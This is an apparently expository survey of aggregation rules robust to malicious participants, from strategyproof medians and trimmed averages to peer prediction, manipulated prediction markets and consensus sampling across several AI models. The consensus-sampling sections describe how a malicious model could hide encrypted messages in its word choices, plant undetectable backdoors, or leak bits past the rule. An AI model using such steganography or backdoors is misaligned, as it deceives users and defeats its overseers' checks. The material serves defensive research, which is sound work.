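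The median also gives people who want the result to be close to their own view no reason to lie. Suppose Ann thinks the answer is 10, and the median is 12 when she says so. Any other report up to 12 leaves the median where it is, and a report above 12 can only push it further from 10. The same reasoning applies in reverse to someone whose view is above the median, and someone whose view is the median already has what she wants. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, as Hervé Moulin showed in 1980. The mean lacks this property. If four people report 10, 11, 12 and 13, a fifth who thinks the answer is 20 gets a mean of 13.2 by being honest and exactly 20 by reporting 54.

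With an even number of reports, the usual practice of taking the midpoint of the middle two lets people gain by misreporting. If one person wants 0 and another wants 1, the midpoint is 0.5, and the first person can get 0 by reporting −1. Always taking the lower of the middle two reports prevents this. It has the same effect as adding a fictitious voter at the bottom of the scale, which is essentially Moulin's remedy.

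### Reports with several numbers

Some reports consist of several numbers, such as a location on a map or a division of a budget. In collaborative machine learning, each user's computer sends a long list of numbers that describes a proposed change to a shared model.

One option is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each number separately. Each result then stays within the range of the honest reports for that number, and no individual can gain by lying, although a group can. But the results may not make sense together. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three honest voters whose preferences are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). If these are shares of a budget, each voter wants to spend everything on a different project, and the coordinate-wise median gives all three projects nothing. The same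 can happen when taking the median of several AI models' probabilities for each possible answer.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. It behaves as if every reporter pulled it towards her own report with equal force. In the budget example, it gives each project a third. A minority of reporters can move it only a limited distance, so designers of secure machine learning often use it.

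A malicious minority can still move the geometric median away from something all the honest people agree on. Suppose three honest people want a depot on a straight east-west road. One wants it at the centre, another 1 km to the west, and the third 1 km to the east. Two malicious people both report a point 1 km north of the centre. The geometric median is then 0.58 km north of the road, while the coordinate-wise median stays at the centre.

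The geometric median isn't truthful either. In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' simplest example, an honest report leaves the result about 15% further from the voter's preferred point than her best lie would. They prove that this percentage has no upper limit. Lying helps most when the other reports are spread out along a line, because a voter can then move the result easily along the line but hardly at all across it. A voter who wants to move it in both directions does better by reporting a point closer to the line, which directs most of her pull along it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in which everyone ends up voting only on the most polarised issue.

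A theorem limits how much a participant can gain by lying in a large group, provided the reports come independently from one smooth distribution and each contains at least five numbers. The limit depends on how unevenly the median resists being moved. If it is equally hard to move in every direction, lying gains almost nothing. If it is four times as hard to move in one direction as in another, the limit on the gain is somewhere between 25% and 300%. A designer could in principle even out the resistance by stretching the space before taking the median, but finding the right stretch is an open problem.

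### How accurate a trimmed average is

An answer within the range of honest reports can still be inaccurate. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) studies which rule for combining reports comes closest to the truth when some experts are malicious.

In the model, $n$ experts report on a yes-or-no question, and each has a private piece of evidence for one answer. All honest experts are equally accurate and report what their evidence suggests. Their errors may be related in ways the designer doesn't know, for example because they used the same faulty instrument. Up to $k$ experts are adversaries who know the right answer, see everyone else's report and collude. The designer wants to minimise regret, which is the expected error of her forecast minus that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows how the honest errors are related.

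If error means the distance between the forecast and the truth, the best rule is the $k$-trimmed average. Suppose two of ten experts are adversaries, and seven of the ten say yes. The rule drops two yeses and two noes, leaving five yeses and one no, so the forecast is 83%.

The worst-case error is easy to work out. Let $e$ be the chance that an honest expert is wrong and $\gamma=k/n$ the share of adversaries. In the worst case all $k$ adversaries give the wrong answer. The rule drops $k$ wrong reports and $k$ right ones, so the average share of wrong reports among those left is

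$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,e}{1-2\gamma}.$$

This equals Guo and Kong's regret formula, because in the worst case the ideal forecaster makes no errors. The table applies the formula to experts who are wrong 15% of the time, assuming both answers are equally likely, and compares the result with the worst cases of two familiar rules.

| Adversaries | Plain average | Trimmed average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
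| none | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| 10% | 23.5% | 16.9% | 33.8% |
| 20% | 32% | 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 40.5% | 26.3% | 52.5% |
| 40% | 49% | 45% | 90% |

The majority vote does badly because just enough honest experts may happen to be wrong at the same time to tip the vote. The vote is then completely wrong, while the trimmed average forecasts about 50%. Once adversaries make up more than 41% of the experts in this example, the designer does best to ignore the experts and always give the same answer.

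The designer also has to know $k$. If ten of 100 experts are adversaries and she drops only five reports at each end, the worst-case error rises from 16.9% to 20.6%. If she drops 20 at each end, it rises to 19.3%. The paper's formula for this case has a sign reversed, which would make dropping too few reports look like an improvement, so these figures come from repeating the calculation above.

If the designer wants to minimise the squared error, which penalises large errors disproportionately, the best rule is more cautious. With 10% adversaries and the same experts, its forecasts range from 17% to 83% instead of 0% to 100%. To use this rule, she has to know how accurate the experts are and how likely each answer was beforehand. Without any of this information, she can do no better than forecasting 50% every time.

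Guo and Kong tested the rules on 100 image classifiers, each trained on 20,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection. Each classifier decided whether a picture belonged to one class, such as cats. They added adversaries that always contradicted the majority of the honest classifiers. A random version of the trimmed rule, which follows a random classifier among those left after trimming, was right about 96% of the time, and so was a majority vote. Picking a classifier from the whole group did much worse, especially with many adversaries. When the adversaries were few and answered at random, plain averaging beat the cautious rule for squared error.

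The majority vote did far better here than in the table because the honest classifiers rarely made so many mistakes on the same picture. If the test pictures had the collection's usual mix of ten equally sized classes, always answering no would be right 90% of the time, so the 96% is less impressive than it looks.

The random rule extends to questions with more than two possible answers. Suppose 17 experts include three adversaries, and ten experts choose answer A, five choose B and two choose C. The rule drops up to three reports for each answer, which leaves seven for A, two for B and none for C, so it picks A with probability 7/9 and B with probability 2/9. But Guo and Kong also find that a small group of adversaries can do a lot of damage when experts may have more varied evidence and make more detailed reports.

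### Why paying for honesty doesn't stop an adversary

Guo and Kong assume that everyone except the adversaries is honest. If the others are merely self-interested, the designer has to pay them to be honest.

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to her forecast and what then happens, so it can be used when the truth eventually comes out. One common rule pays $1-(q-\omega)^2$ dollars for a forecast of probability $q$, where $\omega$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ loses an average of $(q-p)^2$ dollars by forecasting $q$ instead. If she believes it is 80%, she earns an average of 84 cents by forecasting 80% and 20 cents by forecasting zero.

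As in Fiat and colleagues' random-price test, the cost of lying grows with the square of the size of the lie. But a reporter who doesn't care about money won't be deterred by this, and can give a forecast that is as wrong as possible while losing only 64 cents.

The designer cannot later check the answers to many questions, such as whether an essay is well written. Peer prediction handles such questions by paying people according to how their answers compare with those of others. This lets adversaries do a second kind of harm, because everyone else's pay depends partly on what the adversaries report. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021) note in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* that self-interested workers may start giving wrong answers if they think the adversaries have made wrong answers pay better.

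*Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) works out how many adversaries one such scheme can tolerate. Participants submit classifiers that sort items into two classes, and the scheme scores each classifier against those of other participants. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be an honest classifier's error rates on the two classes, and $\alpha^*$ and $\beta^*$ those of the best possible classifier. If a fraction $\gamma$ of participants are adversaries, honesty still pays best if

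$$(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha-\beta)\;>\;\gamma\,(1-\alpha^*-\beta^*).$$

The left side is the share of honest participants times how informative their classifiers are. The right side allows for adversaries who have the best possible classifier and report the opposite of its output. If honest classifiers are wrong 20% of the time on each class and the best possible one is wrong 5% of the time, the scheme tolerates just under 40% adversaries. If the honest error rate falls to 10%, it tolerates 47%.

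Schoenebeck and colleagues study workers who all answer the same batch of similar questions, such as whether there is a bus in each of many pictures. Their mechanisms pay a worker for how much her answers reveal about another worker's. For each pair of possible answers $x$ and $y$, let $P(x,y)$ be how often she answers $x$ and the other worker answers $y$ to the same question. The payment is

$$\frac12\sum_{x,y}\bigl|P(x,y)-P(x)P(y)\bigr|,$$

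where $P(x)P(y)$ is how often the pair would occur if their answers were unrelated. Someone who says yes to everything earns nothing, and changing true answers at random can only lower a worker's pay. If both answers are equally common and two workers are each right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of questions instead of 50%, and the payment is 0.18.

The simplest version compares each worker with one other worker picked at random. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the crowd is hostile, the theorem only limits a worker's gain from lying to about $4\alpha$, even with unlimited questions. With 5% hostile workers, that limit is 0.20, which is more than the whole payment for honesty in the example, so the guarantee is useless here.

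The more robust version compares the worker with every other worker, using different questions for each. A hostile worker can then spoil only one batch of comparisons, and an algorithm from robust statistics finds the pattern that most batches share. As the number of questions grows, the most a worker can gain by lying shrinks towards zero. This version requires the relationship between two honest workers' answers to be the same for every pair.

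It also requires fewer than one worker in 900 to be hostile, so a crowd of 1,000 can include at most one. A related mechanism, which first estimates the right answer to each question and then compares workers with that estimate, needs fewer than one in 2,700. These limits come from the proof of the statistical algorithm, and a better algorithm would raise them without any change to the payments. But the mechanism preserves only self-interested workers' incentive to be honest. It also pays the hostile workers, because Schoenebeck and colleagues leave open how to detect and punish them.

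Adding a few trusted checks can give much better results. In Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar's *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), $n$ workers, only some of them reliable, rate $n$ items. If the manager judges a small number of items herself, she can pick out almost all the good items with few bad ones among them, and neither her workload nor each worker's grows with $n$. This can work even when the reliable workers are a minority, because she can use her own judgements to decide which group of raters to believe.

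### Limiting each rater's influence

A malicious rater needs influence, even if she doesn't want money. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami apply this idea to recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from other people's ratings. These systems attract paid manipulation, such as a side market where customers could pay to have their articles rated highly on the news site Digg.

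Their algorithm, the influence limiter, treats influence as something a rater has to earn:

1. When a rater rates an item, the system records how much this changes its prediction for a particular user.
2. If the user later rates the item too, the system works out whether the change made the prediction better or worse, and adjusts the rater's credit by that amount.
3. The system scales down each new rating so that the damage it could do is never more than the rater's current credit.

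Each rater starts with a credit of $c/n$, where the designer chooses $c$ and $n$. Each rater can therefore do at most $c/n$ of net damage in total, so an attacker with up to $n$ fake accounts can do at most $c$. This bound holds however few raters are honest, whereas a median needs an honest majority.

Suppose the designer sets $c=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, so each new account has a credit of 0.001. An attacker can rate honestly until she has improved the predictions by 5, and then do 5.001 of damage. Users end up only 0.001 worse off than if she had never joined. But the bound adds up errors over items, so it protects users against this strategy only if all items matter equally. An attacker could earn credit on films nobody cares about and spend it on one she wants to promote.

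The drawback is that the system largely ignores honest newcomers' ratings at first, because it takes many ratings to tell a well-informed rater from a random guesser. Resnick and Sami prove that the information the system discards from each honest rater is at most of order $\log(n/c)$, so preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand only about doubles the loss. They also prove that no algorithm with the same protection can do better than this order in the worst case. A system that had to withstand unlimited fake accounts would have to discard all the information from honest raters.

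The bound covers only the immediate effect of each rating. A false rating can also distort later predictions, because the system bases those on all past ratings, and an attacker who knows the algorithm can plan for this. Resnick and Sami consider this manipulation a more serious danger here than in financial markets, but they do not solve the problem.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* deals with a related problem, in which users repeatedly decide whether to interact with one another. Its protocol limits the harm each malicious or incompetent user can do. The worst-case loss for each honest user doesn't depend on the number of users and grows more slowly than the number of interactions. The guarantee applies to every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes.

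### Manipulated prediction markets

In a prediction market, people bet on a question and the price serves as the forecast. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Someone who wants to mislead the people watching the price may be willing to lose money to move it. In 2003, when the US government cancelled its planned Policy Analysis Market, critics worried that terrorists would use trades to draw attention away from their real targets.

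Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that a manipulator may make the price more accurate. If a contract is worth 60 cents and the manipulator pushes the price to 80, anyone who knows its value can sell at 80 and expect to gain 20 cents. Because other traders can profit from the manipulator's losses, they have more reason to find out what the contract is worth.

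In this model, the manipulator has a target price and minds more the further the actual price is from it, but he also cares about his trading profits. The other traders don't know his target, but they anticipate its average value and allow for it, so that average doesn't affect prices. Their uncertainty about the target works like random trading.

Their model builds on one by the economist Albert Kyle, in which a single informed trader trades more heavily when there is more random trading to hide behind. The heavier informed trading exactly offsets the extra random trading, so the price is as accurate as before. More random trading therefore improves the price only if it leads more people to become informed. Suppose finding out the truth costs $40. One informed trader would make $50 from trading, and two would make about $24 each, so only one person does the research. In Kyle's model, the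 price then removes half of the uncertainty about the contract's value, measured as variance. If the typical size of the random trades doubles, so do all these profits. Two informed traders now make $47 each, and a third would cut that to $29, so two people do the research. The price then removes two thirds of the uncertainty.

The argument therefore depends on people who know the manipulator may be present, can find out the truth at a reasonable cost, and have enough money to trade against him. Hanson and Oprea's 2004 draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, also assumes that traders don't mind risk. The title of the published version says only that a manipulator "can aid" accuracy. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post about the article, makes the stronger claim that real-money markets should become more accurate as more wealthy interests are known to want to manipulate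 them.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues set up markets in which outside observers had to forecast an asset's value from its price alone. Some traders had a reason to want particular forecasts and tried to move the price, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate as a result. This supports the view that markets can resist manipulation, but it doesn't show that manipulators make markets more accurate.

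Deck, Lin and Porter (2011, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*) found that well-funded manipulators whose only aim was to manipulate the market could make it uninformative and mislead the people who relied on it. Hanson and Oprea's result doesn't cover a malicious manipulator, because theirs weighs his losses against moving the price to his target. A malicious manipulator can keep the price wherever he wants for as long as he can outspend the better-informed traders.

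### Choosing a team that may contain traitors

Reports can also be about the reporters themselves. In what Constantinescu and Wattenhofer call the Byzantine selection problem, an organiser must choose a team from $n$ candidates. Each candidate states a skill level, and the team's value is the sum of its members' skills. Up to $t$ candidates are traitors whose real value is zero, and the organiser doesn't know which.

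Suppose an organiser must fill one place on a team from two candidates with stated skills of 2 and 1, one of whom is a traitor. Always picking the stronger candidate guarantees a team value of only 0, because that candidate may be the traitor, and the same is true of always picking the weaker one.

Now suppose she picks the stronger candidate with probability $p$. If the stronger one is the traitor, the team is worth $1-p$ on average. If the weaker one is the traitor, it is worth $2p$. Raising $p$ improves one case and worsens the other, so the guarantee is highest when the two are equal:

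$$1-p=2p,\qquad p=\tfrac13 .$$

Picking the stronger candidate one time in three therefore guarantees an average of 2/3, whoever the traitor is. The organiser has to favour the weaker candidate because she loses more by passing over the stronger one if he is honest.

With more candidates and one place, the best method is to take the $i$ candidates with the highest stated skills, for some $i$ above $t$, and choose among them with probabilities proportional to $1/v$, where $v$ is a candidate's skill. The guaranteed average is

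$$\frac{i-t}{\sum_{j=1}^{i} 1/v_j},$$

and the organiser uses whichever $i$ makes this largest. The table shows Constantinescu and Wattenhofer's example with skills of 8, 7, 5 and 4 and one traitor.

| Candidates considered | Chance of each | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 only | 100% | 0 |
| 8 and 7, by a fair coin | 50%, 50% | 3.50 |
| 8 and 7 | 46.7%, 53.3% | 3.73 |
| 8, 7 and 5 | 26.7%, 30.5%, 42.7% | 4.27 |
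| all four | 17.4%, 19.9%, 27.9%, 34.8% | 4.18 |

Including the third candidate helps because it makes the traitor less likely to be chosen. Adding the fourth gives too much weight to someone with little skill. If there is no traitor, the best method averages 6.41, compared with 8 for picking the strongest candidate.

When there are more places than traitors, a fixed choice guarantees the team some value. With two places and one traitor in the same example, a team of the top two candidates is worth at least 7. Randomising does better here too. If the organiser gives the candidates with skills of 8, 7 and 5 a 53%, 61% and 85% chance of a place, the team is worth at least 8.55 on average.

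These guarantees hold only on average. In the single-place example, the organiser ends up with the traitor up to 43% of the time, and anyone who must avoid that outcome may prefer another method. The guarantees also assume that the adversary commits to who the traitors are before the organiser makes her random choice. If it can see the result and then corrupt whoever she has chosen, randomising doesn't help.

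Letting candidates state their own skills creates a further difficulty. Among the candidates the organiser considers, those who state a lower skill are more likely to be chosen, so both traitors and self-interested candidates who want the place have a reason to understate their skill. If one of two candidates is honest and states a skill of 1, a traitor who claims a skill of 0.1 gets the place ten times out of eleven, and the team's average value falls to 0.09. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer's guarantee still holds, because it depends on the stated skills, but it becomes almost worthless. They suggest Eliaz's work on fault-tolerant rules as a starting point for adding incentives to such problems.

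## Consensus sampling from several AI models

Programs, letters and plans can't be combined with a median or a trimmed average as numbers can, so a user who consults several AI models has to choose one model's reply. If one of three models is malicious, picking a model at random returns its reply a third of the time. Picking the best-looking reply may be worse, because a malicious model can write the most attractive one and hide a flaw in it.

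*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes consensus sampling, a rule that returns a reply only if several of the models would have written it with similar probability. Otherwise it abstains and returns nothing. The rule doesn't reward or penalize the models, so it works the same way whatever their goals are.

### Flaws that inspection cannot find

A user could also inspect each reply for flaws, but some would be undetectable to any inspector. For example, a malicious model can hide a secret message in its reply, a technique called steganography. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word at random from several plausible ones. A malicious model can make those choices using the bits of an encrypted message instead of random numbers. Encrypted bits look random to anyone without the key, so the text looks like any other output, but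 an accomplice with the key can read the message.

Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that no efficient test can detect well-made steganography, and Fred Cohen's similar 1987 result about computer viruses. Rewording a text often destroys a hidden message, but some newer schemes survive it.

Consensus sampling relies on how likely each model was to write a reply, which is information the reply itself does not contain. To send a particular message, a malicious model has to assign higher probability to replies that encode it, and nothing leads the other models to favour the same replies.

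### The algorithm

The designer has $k$ models, assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, and allows at most $R$ attempts. For each prompt, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks one of the $k$ models at random, and that model writes a candidate reply $y$.
2. It calculates the probability $p_i(y)$ that each model $i$ would have written $y$, and sorts these probabilities from smallest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to largest, $p_{(k)}(y)$.
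3. It accepts $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest values divided by the average of all $k$:

$$\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i(y)}.$$

4. If it rejects $y$, it starts again from the first step. After $R$ rejections it abstains.

If all the models are equally likely to write $y$, the two averages are equal, so the algorithm always accepts it. If only one model would write $y$ and $s$ is less than $k$, the $s$ smallest probabilities are close to zero, so the algorithm almost always rejects it.

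A language model gives a probability for each next word, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply. The algorithm needs access to these probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and they must be the ones the model actually uses to write its replies. A model cannot report a high probability for every reply, because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, which is easy to check. But the guarantees do not cover a model that writes from one distribution and reports another.

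Suppose there are three models and $s=2$. The two safe models each choose between two good answers, A and B, with equal probability, and the malicious model always gives an unsafe answer, U.

| Candidate | Chance of drawing it | Probabilities under the three models | Chance of accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 75% |
| B | 1/3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 75% |
| U | 1/3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0% |

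For A, the two smallest values average 0.25 and all three average 0.33, a ratio of 75%. For U, the two smallest values are both zero, so the algorithm never returns it. Each round has a 50% chance of returning an answer, so the chance of abstaining halves with each additional round and is about 3% after five.

The result depends on $s$. With $s=1$, a reply needs support from every model, so the malicious model can block both A and B, and the algorithm always abstains. With $s=3$, the algorithm accepts everything and returns U a third of the time. If two of the three models were malicious and both always gave U, the algorithm with $s=2$ would either return U or abstain.

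### Why the risk stays low

The algorithm draws $y$ with a probability equal to the average of all $k$ values, and that average is also the denominator of the acceptance probability. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a given round draws and accepts $y$:

$$g(y)=\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y).$$

Now let $U$ be any set of unsafe replies and $S$ any group of $s$ models. The $s$ smallest probabilities for a reply cannot add up to more than the probabilities that the models in $S$ give it. Adding this up over all the replies in $U$ shows that one round returns an unsafe reply with probability at most

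$$\frac1s\sum_{i\in S}p_i(U),$$

which is the average risk of the models in $S$. There are at most $R$ rounds, so the total risk is at most $R$ times that average. Since $S$ can be any group of $s$ models, it can be the safest $s$, whoever they are.

If at least $s$ models each have a one-in-a-million chance of planting a certain backdoor in a program, the risk after ten rounds is at most one in 100,000, whatever the other models do. The designer doesn't have to know what the backdoor looks like, because the proof holds for every set of replies. But the guarantee is only useful against flaws that safe models almost never produce. If the safe models give a bad answer 1% of the time, the upper bound on the risk after ten rounds is 10%.

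The risk is also at most $1/Z$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models, where $Z$ is the chance that a round ends in an answer. This bound holds however many rounds there are. In the example with A, B and U, $Z$ is one half, so the risk is at most twice that average. Kalai and colleagues prove that if any $s$ of the models might be the safe ones, no rule that always answers can guarantee a smaller multiple than $1/Z$.

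### How much a malicious model can leak

A malicious model can still influence which safe answer the user gets. If it always gives A instead of U, the algorithm returns A twice as often as B. The model can send a faint signal to an accomplice by choosing which answer to give.

Kalai and colleagues limit this signal by describing another procedure that gives the same results. In this version, only the safe models write drafts, $R$ of them in total. Someone who knows all the models' probabilities then goes through the drafts in order and accepts each one with probability

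$$\frac{\sum_{i\le s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\sum_{i\in S}p_i(y)},$$

where $S$ is now the group of safe models. Each round again draws and accepts $y$ with probability $g(y)$, so the user cannot tell the two procedures apart. But the malicious models now affect only which of the $R$ drafts the user gets, if any. There are $R+1$ possibilities, so a reply can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits. With 15 rounds, that is 4 bits.

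The actual leak can be much smaller. In the example, a malicious model that backs A to send a 1 and B to send a 0 conveys only about 0.08 bits per answer.

### How often the algorithm abstains

The risk guarantee holds even if the safe models disagree, but the algorithm may then never answer. The overlap of a group of models $J$ measures how far they agree:

$$\Delta(J)=\sum_y \min_{i\in J}p_i(y).$$

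It is 1 if the models have identical distributions and 0 if no reply is possible under all of them.

Suppose $a=k-s$ models may be malicious and more than half of the $k$ models are safe. There are then at least $a+1$ safe models. Take any $a+1$ of them as the group $J$. Only $s-1$ models are outside the group, so the $s$ smallest probabilities for any reply must include at least one from inside it. The $s$-th smallest probability is therefore at least as large as the lowest one in the group. Adding this up over all replies gives $Z\ge\Delta(J)/s$, so the chance of abstaining is at most

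$$\left(1-\frac{\Delta(J)}{s}\right)^{R}.$$

With three models, $s=2$ and an overlap of 0.2 between the two safe models, the chance that the algorithm abstains after $R$ rounds could be $0.9^R$. It might therefore abstain 35% of the time after ten rounds, and it could take 44 rounds to bring this below 1%.

Without a safe majority, malicious models can block every answer by assigning zero probability to anything the safe models would write. The risk guarantee still holds as long as $s$ models are safe.

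### Earlier consensus algorithms

In 2023, Vyas, Kakade and Barak used agreement between models to prevent copyright infringement. They train models on separate parts of a data set and return only what the models agree on, so a passage that one model has memorised is unlikely to appear in the output. Their method assumes that no model is malicious. Kalai and colleagues compare it to their own method with $s=1$.

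Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), applied a similar idea to a program that learns by watching a demonstrator. The program keeps many hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading hypotheses gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator what to do. As long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, a false hypothesis cannot make the program do something that the demonstrator would almost never do. The program asks less often as it learns. Consensus sampling has no demonstrator to consult, so it abstains instead.

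### Tests on language models

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling on language models. They wanted to learn from several suppliers' training data when some of it might be poisoned, so they trained a separate model on each data set and looked for agreement among the models. The table shows how often consensus sampling answered when allowed up to 64 attempts per request in the first row and up to 20 in the others.

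| Task | Models | $s$ | Replies returned | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 2, each trained to open with its own code word | 1 | 0 of 64 | – |
| Medical questions | 6, five trained on bad advice | 1 | 89 of 320 | 2 |
| Medical questions | 4, one trained on bad advice | 1 | 2 of 80 | 0 |
| Medical questions | 4, one trained on bad advice | 3 | 78 of 80 | 1 |
| Classifying short commands | 4, one trained on bad advice | 1 | 326 of 360 | – |

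In the first row, each model began almost every reply with a word that the other almost never used, so they could not agree on any complete reply. The models agreed much more often when classifying commands, because there are few ways to write a short, structured answer.

Raising $s$ from 1 to 3 left the badly trained model unable to block answers. But the result is probably better than a real user could expect, because the other three models had learned from the same data and differed only in the random numbers used in training. On their own, those three models gave bad advice about 4% of the time. The risk theorem gave almost no protection here, since its limit was 20 times that rate, or 83%. The algorithm did far better than this limit, with one bad reply in 80 requests.

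### Long replies

Equally good models may rarely agree on a long text. Suppose two safe models often choose between two equally good wordings, and one picks the first wording 60% of the time while the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 80% for a single choice, about 4% for a text with 100 independent choices, and about one in 20,000 for a text with 400.

With $s=2$ and a malicious third model that supports none of these texts, the user needs 10 rounds to have a 99% chance of getting an answer if there is a single choice, about 200 if there are 100 choices and about 170,000 if there are 400.

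Real models may do better than this, because their choices are not independent. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model tends to continue a punctuation style it finds in the first half of a text, even if it would not have chosen that style itself. But they cite experiments in which Vyas and colleagues found little overlap between models trained in the same way.

They suggest several ways to increase the overlap. One is to use the method for answers with few possible wordings, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. Another is to have a small, less capable model write every reply, with short hints from the large models. The small model is less likely to plant a sophisticated flaw, and the large models could check its reply at the end. A third is to multiply every acceptance probability by $2^L$, capped at 1. This makes the algorithm abstain much less often, but it also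 multiplies the limit on risk by $2^L$ and lets up to $L$ more bits leak.

### Agreeing one word at a time

Narang and colleagues avoid most of the abstentions by looking for agreement on each next token (a word or part of a word) instead of on the whole reply. Their minimum rule gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any model gives it, then scales these probabilities up so they add to 1. A second rule starts from the original model, before the extra training. It changes a token's probability only if all the trained models changed it in the same direction, and then only by the smallest of their changes.

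With six models, five of them trained on bad medical advice, the results for 320 medical questions were as follows.

| Method | Replies returned | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 320 | 3 |
| One model trained on all the data | 320 | 28 |
| Minimum rule | 320 | 22 |
| Rule based on the original model | 320 | 5 |
| Consensus sampling on whole replies | 89 | 2 |

The rule based on the original model did much better than the minimum rule, but it depends on the original model being safe, because it uses that model's probabilities when the trained models disagree.

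Scaling up the probabilities weakens the guarantee for long replies. Under the minimum rule, if the models' overlap is 95% at every token, each token can become up to $1/0.95$ times as likely as under the safest model. Over 100 tokens, this can make an unsafe reply about 170 times as likely. Consensus sampling would abstain more often on longer replies, but this rule keeps answering, so the risk grows with length.

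Running several models for every token is also slow. Narang and colleagues therefore train a new model on the group's replies, so users need to run only one. In their command-classification tests, the new model gave about as little bad medical advice as the group. In the six-model test, bad replies rose from 5 to 12 out of 320, although the two tests were not run under identical conditions.

### Always giving an answer

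*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It begins with the same $R$ rounds but records every rejected reply. If it rejects all of them, it takes up to $s$ replies that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the $k-s$ largest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the reply with the highest total.

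This last step can favour a malicious model. In the example with answers A, B and U, the total is the single highest probability, which is 1 for U and 0.5 for A or B. With one round, the algorithm returns U a third of the time, the same as picking a model at random. With two rounds it returns U two times in nine, and with ten rounds about once in 10,000, whereas ordinary consensus sampling never returns U.

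When the safe models disagree, Reliable Consensus Sampling can return a malicious model's output more often than picking a model at random would. Suppose one safe model chooses evenly between A and B, another chooses evenly between C and D, and a malicious model always outputs U. Consensus sampling always abstains. Reliable Consensus Sampling with two rounds returns U whenever the malicious model produced at least one of the two drafts, which happens 56% of the time, compared with 33% for picking a model at random.

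The risk bound in Cui and colleagues' paper reflects this problem. It is the earlier limit plus

$$(1-Z)^R\,\rho(U),$$

where $\rho(U)$ is the chance that the last step returns an unsafe reply. They argue that this extra term becomes negligible as $R$ grows, but $R$ has to be large compared with $1/Z$. In the example of a text with 400 choices of wording, $1/Z$ is about 37,000.

Cui and colleagues compared the two algorithms in simulations. They based the safe models' probabilities on the outputs of real language models and altered those probabilities to create the unsafe models. They report how often a safe model wrote the final reply and how often each algorithm abstained. In the remaining cases, an unsafe model wrote the reply.

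| Setting | Consensus sampling: abstained | Consensus sampling: reply from an unsafe model | Reliable version: reply from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | 72% | 8% | 17% |
| Half unsafe | 73% | 12% | 19% |
| Unsafe models collude | 83% | 16% | 32% |
| Average | 76% | 12% | 23% |

Removing abstention therefore roughly doubled the number of replies from unsafe models, but it also raised replies from safe models from 13% to 77%. The new algorithm is better for a user who needs an answer every time, but worse for one who would rather get no answer than one with a planted flaw.

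These figures are based on which model wrote a reply, not on whether the reply was harmful. An unsafe model may write a harmless reply, and consensus sampling is meant to accept such a reply if the safe models would also have written it.

Cui and colleagues add a feedback step. When a reply turns out to be unsafe, the algorithm finds the model that gave it the highest probability and excludes that model from similar tasks. The step identified unsafe models correctly about 90% of the time. But it depends on someone discovering that the reply was unsafe, and consensus sampling was designed for flaws that nobody can detect.

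### Many replies

Kalai and colleagues' main guarantees all apply to a single reply. If each reply has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of containing a backdoor, 1,000 replies have up to a 1% chance of containing at least one.

Harm that builds up over several replies is harder to limit. With 15 rounds and a leak of up to 4 bits per reply, 32 replies could in principle reveal a 128-bit encryption key.

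Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, calculates the difference for a simpler scheme in which one vetted model writes $n$ drafts and another program picks the one to return. Any particular reply becomes at most $n$ times as likely as with one draft, because it has only $n$ chances to appear. Over $m$ replies, however, a particular conversation can become up to $n^m$ times as likely.

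Vijayavallabh applies this to 50-token passages from copyrighted books. The vetted model has about a one in $10^{69}$ chance of reproducing a typical one. With 64 drafts per reply, the chance that any of 10,000 replies contains the whole passage is below one in $10^{60}$. But if the program that picks the drafts is working with the user, it could release the passage in pieces, and the guarantee against this holds for only 38 replies. Users who might share what they receive would have to split those 38 replies among them, and few public services could accept such a limit.

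### Flaws that several models share

Consensus sampling cannot distinguish a good answer from a flawed one if enough models share the flaw. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. To get a backdoor past the algorithm, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than $k-s$ models. A single jailbreak prompt, however, often works on many models, including ones from different developers.

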